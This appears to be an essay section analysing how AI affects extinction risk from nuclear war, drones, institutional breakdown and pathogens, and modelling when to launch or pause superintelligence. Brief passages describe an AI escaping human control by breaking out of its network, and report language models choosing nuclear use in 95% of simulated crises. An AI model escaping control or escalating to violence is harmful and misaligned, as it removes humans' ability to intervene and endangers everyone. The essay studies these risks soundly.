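AI could also leave leaders less time to notice a mistake. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide how to respond, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). New hypersonic weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. AI is only part of the reason, since ground radar also detects these weapons later because they fly lower than ordinary ballistic missiles. A country with early-warning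 satellites may still see the launch.

The article puts less weight on the risk that AI will launch the weapons itself. Researchers at King's College London found that language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. But a simulation gives a model no real authority, and leaders have little wish to hand over theirs. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the power to start a nuclear launch.

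In *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, a researcher at Rethink Priorities tentatively estimated that AI makes nuclear war about 30% more likely over thirty years, which would raise a 10% chance to 13%, for example. If the same relative increase applied to Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war this century, that risk would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1.3 in 1,000. This is a serious increase, but the risk would still be far below his estimate for engineered pandemics.

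Nuclear war could directly cause extinction, though this is unlikely, and weaker deterrence makes such a war more likely. Faster AI development probably raises the yearly risk, because countries need years to adapt by building new submarines or agreeing on new rules, but slower development leaves more years in which a war could happen. Ordinary nuclear risk, unlike the risk of a war over superintelligence, would exist even if nobody were building advanced AI, so it is one of the background risks that an early aligned superintelligence might reduce.

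How much AI would reduce these risks is uncertain. Kreps hopes that AGI could help rivals predict each other's reactions in a crisis, and a superintelligence might also help them verify disarmament. But Fearon's argument applies here too. If AGI can't reliably find hidden weapons or build a perfect defence against them, it can't remove the nuclear threat by force. A superintelligence might overcome those limits, but otherwise governments would have to agree to disarm, which they could already do.

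### Cheap autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told 80,000 Hours that warfare will probably shift towards large swarms of autonomous drones over the next several decades. The AI Frontiers article on nuclear war reports that in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States, both sides used AI to find targets, and Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles. This shows how quickly militaries are adopting AI, but using AI to help people choose targets does not make a weapon autonomous.

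Drones are a poor way to cause extinction because, unlike pathogens, they don't copy themselves. If each drone cost $500 and half of them killed one person each, killing 8 billion people would take 16 billion drones and $8 trillion. That is roughly three times what the world's governments spent on their militaries in 2024. Finding the last survivors would be as hard as after a pandemic, and probably only an AI that had already escaped human control could do it.

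The more realistic danger is that autonomous weapons start or widen a war. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, and compares it to the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. A stock exchange can limit the damage by halting trading and cancelling some trades, but a missile strike can't be undone. If the fighting involved nuclear powers, a mistake involving drones could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons.

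Rapid AI progress would make autonomous weapons more dangerous if armies deployed them before agreeing on ways to stop an accidental exchange. But slowing the most advanced AI would help only a little, because a drone doesn't need superintelligence to recognise a vehicle or a face. A dominant aligned superintelligence could probably stop people from using such weapons, though it might need a great many of its own. If several countries had superintelligences, they would still need a treaty.

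### Institutions under rapid economic change

Samuel Hammond, an economist, thinks the main danger comes before superintelligence. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), he argues that AI only has to be as good as human experts to overwhelm existing institutions. A company could then copy its AI workers billions of times. People would rely on those institutions to manage every later AI risk, so if the institutions handle superintelligence badly, it will probably be because they have already handled the earlier changes badly.

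Hammond uses the Solow model, a standard account of economic growth in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Copying AI workers increases only the labour. In a common version of the model, output is proportional to:

capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

If labour grew tenfold and capital stayed the same, output would rise about 4.6 times. Further growth would require more computers, power stations and factories, and Hammond accepts that capital will be the limit. Yet he also expects 5,000 years of economic history to happen in a couple of months, a speed-up of about 30,000 times. A century of progress in a decade would be a speed-up of ten times. Hammond's figure is very hard to believe when growth depends on building physical capital.

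His argument about order doesn't need such an extreme figure. A government that takes five years to reform its taxes and welfare system could fail even if the change took three. A RAND (2026) perspective warns that disruptive AI incidents may become persistent, and that disruption spreading through infrastructure and labour markets could test states' capacity and even their survival. Mazarr is more optimistic about the pace. He expects AI to advance unevenly, with many of its benefits taking years to appear because people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. If he is right, institutions will have longer to adapt, though they may have to deal with many smaller crises.

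Institutional breakdown can't easily cause extinction by itself. States have collapsed many times, causing terrible suffering, but most of their people have survived. A breakdown would mainly weaken protection against other dangers. For example, a biological attack would be more likely to succeed without working health services and laboratory inspections. Governments might also lose track of nuclear material, or fail to enforce the safety rules for AI.

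Developing AI faster would help least against this danger. If Hammond is right about the order of events, the disruption comes from AI that people must build before superintelligence, so superintelligence would arrive too late to prevent it, though it might help people rebuild afterwards. Slower development would give institutions more time to adapt, though they might waste it.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend preparations that would be useful however fast AI advances. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled attacks, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr similarly recommends protecting power grids and other infrastructure, and planning how society would operate when some of its systems fail. Such measures would help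 against both war and institutional breakdown, and they don't depend on building a superintelligence first.

### Loss of control over AI

An AI that escaped human control could also kill everyone, but this risk should be counted separately from the other routes to extinction. Brundage describes a system that understands what people want but pursues something else, and that may break out of its computer network so that nobody can interfere. Someone who wants superintelligence soon accepts some risk of this in exchange for less risk from pathogens and war, so it would be a mistake to count the same risk as a reason to hurry.

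Suppose that, over ten years without superintelligence, pathogens carry a 0.23% risk of extinction and nuclear war carries 0.01%, and that launching a superintelligence carries a 5% risk that humans lose control of it and go extinct. Delaying the launch by ten years then adds at most about 0.24 percentage points of risk, even if an aligned system would remove both background risks completely. Adding all three figures to get 5.24 points would be a mistake, because the 5% comes from the launch and waiting doesn't increase it.

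A more careful argument for haste is that an aligned superintelligence could stop anyone else from building a misaligned one, which is a reason to want a careful developer to finish before a careless one. But speeding up the whole field speeds up both developers, and it doesn't make the careful one more likely to finish first unless that developer gets most of the extra speed. The pressure of a close race could also make the careful developer less careful.

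Less capable AI could also escape control and do harm each year before superintelligence exists. An aligned superintelligence might end that danger, so delaying it could add some risk. But these less capable systems are also products of AI development, and governments could reduce the danger by restricting them, an option they don't have for an asteroid or a pathogen that someone already knows how to make.

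## How the two risks trade off when choosing the pace of AI

If extinction is all that matters, the best pace of AI depends on whether another year of waiting adds more risk from pathogens and war than the extra year of safety work removes from the launch of a superintelligence. Nobody knows the true figures for this comparison, but a few simple models show which figures matter most and what changes if AI makes biology more dangerous for a while.

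### When to stop waiting

Binder published the simplest of these models in 2021, and Bostrom calls it "minimalist". It has a constant background hazard, d, which is the yearly risk of extinction from everything except the launch. It also has a launch risk, p(T), which is the chance that a superintelligence launched after T years causes extinction. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch:

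chance of survival = exp(−d × T) × (1 − p(T))

The model assumes that a successful launch ends all later extinction risk.

Suppose people consider waiting a little longer. The launch risk falls by r × p per year, where r is the relative rate of safety progress. If r is 10% and the launch risk is 20%, for example, the launch risk is falling by 2 percentage points a year. The cost of waiting is d × (1 − p) per year, because a disaster during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. People should keep waiting while the gain exceeds the cost, and launch when the two are equal:

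r × p = d × (1 − p), so p = d ÷ (d + r)

Setting the derivative of the survival chance to zero gives the same answer. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. If the background hazard is 1% a year and safety progress is unchanged, that threshold rises to about 9%.

The table shows how long people should wait if an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk:

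| Background hazard per year | Rate of safety progress | Launch risk at the best moment | Wait | Total risk, wait and launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 17 years | 23% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.3% | 17 years | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 39 years | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 170 years | 23% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | None | 50% |

Up to a point, slower safety progress means a longer wait, because the risk takes longer to fall. But if progress is so slow that waiting achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. This result depends on the background hazard staying at 0.1% forever, which would make extinction eventually certain and even a very risky launch worthwhile. A society that could lower the hazard in other ways, such as with better biological defences, would have no reason to accept a 50% risk.

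The background hazard in the table is also higher than many forecasts. The specialists' forecasts in the 2022 forecasting tournament imply a rate of about 0.023% a year for engineered pandemics. At that rate, people should wait 54 years, until the launch risk is 0.23%. At the superforecasters' rate, they should wait about a century. Few people expect safety research to keep improving at 10% a year for that long, so the exact dates mean little. But if the specialists are roughly right, engineered pandemics are not a good reason to accept a launch risk of several percent.

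Individual governments might accept more risk than would be best for humanity. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, and cared about nothing else, would launch AI once the launch risk fell to about 9%, even if humanity's background hazard was only 0.1%. Safety research could then backfire. If researchers published a technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, this government would launch immediately, even though waiting a few more years might have brought a treaty or a better technique.

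### Estimates of what a year is worth

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimates both sides of the trade-off. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment work would reduce this risk by about 1 percentage point. At that rate, researchers would solve the problem in about fifty years. This steady rate assumes that diminishing returns would roughly cancel out the benefits of having more researchers and more realistic AI systems to study.

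By comparison, McAleese put the accumulated state risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at 0.003% a year, about 300 times less than the gain from a year of alignment work. If there were no other risks, a thousand-year delay would add only about 3%. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put the risk from new technologies other than AI, including engineered pathogens, much higher, at about 8% over the century.

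If that 8% were spread evenly, it would be about 0.08% a year, and an extra year of alignment work would still remove about twelve times as much risk as it added. Binder's reasoning slightly strengthens the case for waiting, because the risk added by waiting has to be multiplied by the chance that the launch would succeed. When the launch risk is 50% and falling by 1 point a year, the background hazard would have to exceed 2% a year before launching sooner reduced the total risk. At a launch risk of 20%, the threshold is 1.25%.

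But the risk from new technologies probably won't be spread evenly. If AI compressed a century of discoveries into a decade, most of the 8% risk might fall within those ten years, at about 0.8% a year. That is much closer to the value of a year of alignment work. It still wouldn't necessarily justify hurrying, because faster AI development could also bring the dangerous decade forward.

The 1 point a year is the weakest part of the estimate. McAleese describes several ways delay could make a launch more dangerous. Computer hardware might become so cheap that many small teams could build a superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford safety researchers. Worse relations between countries could also make cooperation harder. If such effects outweighed the progress in alignment, waiting would increase both risks. McAleese therefore recommends actions that would help at almost any pace,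 such as safety research and reducing other existential risks, and does not include accelerating AI.

### A dangerous transition period

Binder's model has a constant background hazard, but AI could raise the hazard during the transition period, before it can prevent a biological extinction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of biological extinction during this period is 0.2% a year, and that the period lasts ten years if AI develops at a moderate pace but three years if it develops fast.

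| What the hazard depends on | Risk over ten years | Risk over three years | Gain from haste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years spent in the period | 2.0% | 0.6% | 1.4 points |
| Discoveries made in the period | 2.0% | 2.0% | None |

In the second row, scientists make the same discoveries in three years instead of ten, so the yearly hazard rises to about 0.67% and the total risk stays at 2.0%. The real risk probably depends on both the number of years and the number of discoveries. If each accounted for half of it, taking three years instead of ten would reduce the total from 2.0% to 1.3%.

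Moving fast also means losing seven years of safety work. Even in the first row, it is worthwhile only if losing those years adds less than about 1.4 points to the risk from AI. On McAleese's estimate, it would add 7 points, five times that limit. If the launch risk instead fell by 10% each year, losing seven years would leave it about twice as high as it would otherwise be. Moving fast would then be worthwhile only if the launch risk after the fast route was below about 2.7%.

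Faster AI development would be worth 7 percentage points of added AI risk only if the biological hazard were about 1.1% a year, nearly fifty times the rate implied by the tournament specialists' forecasts. Someone who thinks AI will make biology that dangerous can consistently favour speed only if they also think that the danger accumulates over time and that faster development would shorten the dangerous period rather than just start it earlier.

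### When to pause

A pause adds much less extinction risk before the transition period than during it. Suppose the biological hazard is 0.01% a year before the period and 0.2% a year during it. A five-year pause would then add about 0.05 percentage points of extinction risk before the period and about 1 point during it. With safety progress of 10% a year, Binder's formula puts the launch risk worth accepting at about 0.1% before the period and about 2% during it.

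A pause that starts before the transition period adds little biological risk only if it holds back the AI that speeds up biology. If governments stopped companies from training the largest general models but let them keep improving specialised biology tools, the transition period could begin during the pause, and every further year of pausing would then add considerable risk. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether the period has already begun, so nobody can be sure that a low-risk pause is still possible.

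An early pause can do political harm too. Bostrom warns that people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would be more useful. Development might also continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. And a pause could become permanent, which would prevent an aligned superintelligence from ever reducing the background risk.

Safety work may also be more productive later. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers have to study earlier systems and guess which methods will work on AGI. Once AGI exists, they can study it directly and use it in their research. So although a year in the transition period may add more biological risk than an earlier year, it may also remove more AI risk.

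### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

Bostrom bases his 2026 advice on this difference. He divides the time before launch into Phase 1, which lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2, a deliberate pause before developers deploy it widely. He expects very rapid safety progress during the first weeks or months of Phase 2, fast progress for about another year, and then several years of progress at roughly the Phase 1 rate. After that, progress would be very slow.

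He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. If decision-makers can also choose how long Phase 1 takes, it is often best to shorten it, because they then reach the rapid safety gains sooner.

The model treats biological risk as a possible rise in deaths during Phase 2. Bostrom says AI systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make new and more lethal bioweapons, and could make drone swarms and major wars more likely. He thinks that if the global death rate changes dramatically around that time, it will more likely rise than fall, because new medicines need long trials before they save many lives. The possible rise in deaths is a reason to keep the pause short.

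When he doubles the yearly chance of death from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20, the best pause becomes shorter, but the effect is "fairly modest". It would be larger if the danger rose further. Most of the value of the pause comes from its first months, which are worth having even in a very dangerous world.

Doubling the chance of death is a severe test, because in a population of 8 billion it would mean about 200 million extra deaths a year. The tournament specialists' figures for engineered pandemics, including the small chance of extinction, imply an average of a little over 2 million a year. If 200 million extra deaths a year would change the best pause only modestly, 2 million would hardly affect it.

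### Why the model favours speed

Bostrom counts the deaths of existing people from all causes, and most people die of age and illness. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%.

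When waiting can make the launch safer, his simplest timing model gives nearly the same formula as Binder's:

launch risk at the best moment = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of death before the launch (1 in 40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the yearly chance afterwards (1 in 1,400, or about 0.07%). With safety progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 19%, compared with 1% in Binder's model at a background hazard of 0.1%. If the launch risk starts at 50%, people would wait about nine years instead of 39.

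Biological extinction risk is a small addition to a 2.5% yearly chance of death, but a large addition to a 0.1% background hazard. Adding 0.2% a year to each gives:

| What the model counts | Wait without the added biological risk | Wait with it | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths of existing people from all causes | 9.5 years | 8.8 years | About 8 months |
| Extinction only | 39 years | 28 years | About 11 years |

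Engineered pathogens therefore matter much more to someone who counts only extinction, but that person would also wait far longer than someone who counts every death. So the extinction risk in the second row can't justify the urgency in the first.

In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch superintelligence comes later if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, because centuries of extra life then count for less. The best time comes sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, but only up to a limit. With the same 3% discount and safety progress of 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 35%, because waiting would still improve the chance of reaching that future. Bostrom adds that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young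 and comfortable.

He also considers a developer who doesn't know how risky its system is. The developer repeats a safety test as the system improves, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its risk at the time. If the risk stayed the same, a system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, while one with a 20% risk would do so about half the time. Such tests can identify very risky systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails, rather than fix the length of the pause in advance. This plan helps only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result.

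### The same advice for extinction risk

Bostrom leaves extinction-focused analysis for later, but his account of how safety progress changes over time is also relevant to extinction risk. The account supports one half of his advice better than the other.

The short pause looks good even if it falls within the transition period. Suppose AGI is ready to deploy with a launch risk of 10%, and the first year of a pause would halve that risk. That year would remove 5 points of AI risk and add about 0.2 points of biological risk. Now suppose that some years later the launch risk is down to 3% and is falling by only 5% of its level each year. Another year of pause would then remove 0.15 points of AI risk and add about 0.19 points of biological risk, so the pause should end. If the biological hazard were 0.023% a year instead of 0.2%, the pause should continue until the launch risk was below 0.5%.

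The case for reaching AGI quickly is weaker. In his model, a shorter Phase 1 saves people who would otherwise die of ordinary causes before superintelligence could help them, but those deaths don't bring humanity closer to extinction. If the background hazard is low before the transition period, a slower Phase 1 adds little extinction risk and gives more time for safety work and for governments to build biological defences. Speed would still help if the world were already in a dangerous state, or if a careful developer needed it to stay ahead of a careless one.

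The length of the pause also depends on who controls it. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead over competitors by pausing, since this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. He says any such lead is currently only a few months. If biological risk is 0.2% a year, a six-month pause would add about 0.1 percentage points. Competition is therefore likely to end such a pause long before the added biological risk outweighs the benefits of pausing.

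### Growth through a dangerous era

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask more broadly whether speeding up technology in general makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. In their basic model, the hazard depends only on the current state of technology, so the risk of passing through a state is its yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years spent there.

If technology moves through the same states faster, humanity spends less time in each dangerous one and the total risk falls. The hazard may rise sooner, which can make progress look like a mistake to people at the time, but it also falls sooner. Stopping progress for good would leave the hazard at its current level forever, which would eventually make a catastrophe certain. If the world went back to 1924, for example, the yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological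 dangers of the past century again.

Speed doesn't help in the same way if the danger comes from making discoveries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in their conference slides, describe this with an exponent, ζ (zeta), which sets how sharply the hazard rises with the pace of discovery. The table applies it to the illustrative transition period, which carries a 2.0% risk if it lasts ten years:

| ζ | What it means | Risk if the period lasts three years |
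| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The pace of discovery doesn't affect the yearly hazard | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | The hazard rises more slowly than the pace | 1.1% |
| 1 | Each discovery carries a fixed risk | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | Faster discoveries are somewhat more dangerous | 3.6% |
| 2 | Faster discoveries are much more dangerous | 6.4% |

The essay on AI and biological extinction predicts that oversight will fall behind when science speeds up, which implies that ζ is greater than 1. Nobody has measured ζ for biology.

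When both kinds of risk exist, the safest pace may lie between very fast and very slow. Suppose that, at a moderate pace, 1.5 percentage points of the 2.0% come from time spent in the period, and the other 0.5 come from discoveries with a ζ of 2. Going 1.7 times as fast would lower the total to about 1.7%, but going 3.3 times as fast would raise it to about 2.1%, and going half as fast would raise it to about 3.2%.

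This matches a passage from the December 2025 version of the work, quoted in 2PM's commentary on it, *Strategy* (2026). According to the passage, the growth rate that minimises risk can be finite, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that time itself becomes dangerous once any risk exists. That is true of state risk, but it doesn't follow that faster growth is always safer. In the abstract of the same version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate "may easily be high". That rate could still be lower than the one AI could produce.

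### Wealth and safety

Moving through a dangerous period faster helps only if a safer one follows. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* gave an early argument that one does. It suggests that existential risk may follow a Kuznets curve, first rising and then falling as societies get richer, as pollution often does. Poor societies accept danger because they badly need the extra income, but as they get richer, another dollar matters less and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The paper adds that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research fall fast.

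The later model with Trammell makes this more precise. Society gives up part of the consumption that its technology allows in order to be safer, and the hazard is proportional to:

technology^α × (share of possible consumption kept)^β

Suppose the hazard is proportional to the level of technology (α = 1) and to the square of the share of output that people consume (β = 2). If technology doubles and people halve that share, they consume as much as before, but the hazard falls by half (2 × ¼ = ½). Growth can therefore fund enough safety to lower the hazard, even if every new technology raises it by itself. People who expect a richer future also have more reason to protect it, so the prospect of growth can lower the hazard before the growth arrives.

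The argument depends on safety policy keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace, however fast technology grows. If technology grows slowly enough, the yearly hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever. If technology grows faster and safety measures don't improve faster too, that chance falls to zero. This closely resembles the worry in biology that AI will speed up research while laws, factories and inspections continue at their usual pace.

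Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore attach three conditions to their conclusion that people who want to minimise total risk should prefer faster AI development:

- AI speeds up technology across the board.
- The hazard depends mainly on the state of technology, or rises not much faster than the pace of discovery.
- Policymakers make the best trade-off between consumption and safety.

The first condition is doubtful in biology, since AI can speed up vaccine design far more than factory construction. Whether the second holds is unknown. The third fits badly with the years after COVID-19, when governments neglected cheap protections such as respirators and clean air. The paper also says that its conclusion doesn't bear on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or whether to slow down particular areas of it. A person could therefore accept the whole model and still want to restrict AI in the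 riskiest parts of biology.

Carl Shulman, quoted in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that the original model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. In practice, each country pays for its own safety measures while others share the benefit, so each has a reason to spend too little, even when growth has made them all richer.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* also worries that the argument for pressing on may fail if the yearly risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose the world could either stay at its current risk of 0.01% a year or cross the peak at a total risk of 5%. The risk from staying would take about 500 years to add up to 5%. It would eventually exceed the risk of crossing, but people could use those centuries to make the crossing safer. The commenter also suggests flattening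 the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety, without slowing growth.

### Whether risk will fall at all

Thorstad doubts that safer times are coming. Harris, who summarises his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, reports that Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's the best argument for a temporary "time of perils" but has three objections to it:

- The model links risk to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology.
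- More work on safety may not be enough to control the risks.
- Even if the model describes the best policy correctly, real societies may not follow it.

These objections are to the 2020 version. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. The current model does answer the first objection, because the hazard now rises directly with technology. The other two still apply. The new formula assumes that people can always reduce the hazard by giving up more consumption, but some weapons might be unstoppable no matter how much people spend. The model also still relies on good policy to bring the hazard down.

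Thorstad finds the other arguments for a safer future weaker. One is that human wisdom will catch up with human power, but he thinks nobody has stated this argument precisely enough to be convincing. Another is that settling other planets will protect humanity. That would help against an asteroid, but probably not against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

If Thorstad is right, the case for hurrying AI is much weaker. With a constant risk of 20% a century, humanity would last about five centuries on average, whatever order its technologies arrived in. Removing all the risk from a single century would add about one century to that average. The extra century would matter a great deal to the people living in it, but it is far shorter than the billion-year future that makes extinction seem so much worse than other disasters.

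Commenters on Harris's summary noted that Thorstad's paper discusses AGI only in a footnote. One objected that AGI is the main reason most people believe the danger is temporary. Another replied that the idea of an aligned AI fixing everything forever is "severely unproven". This disagreement especially affects the argument for haste, which depends on the reduction in risk lasting.
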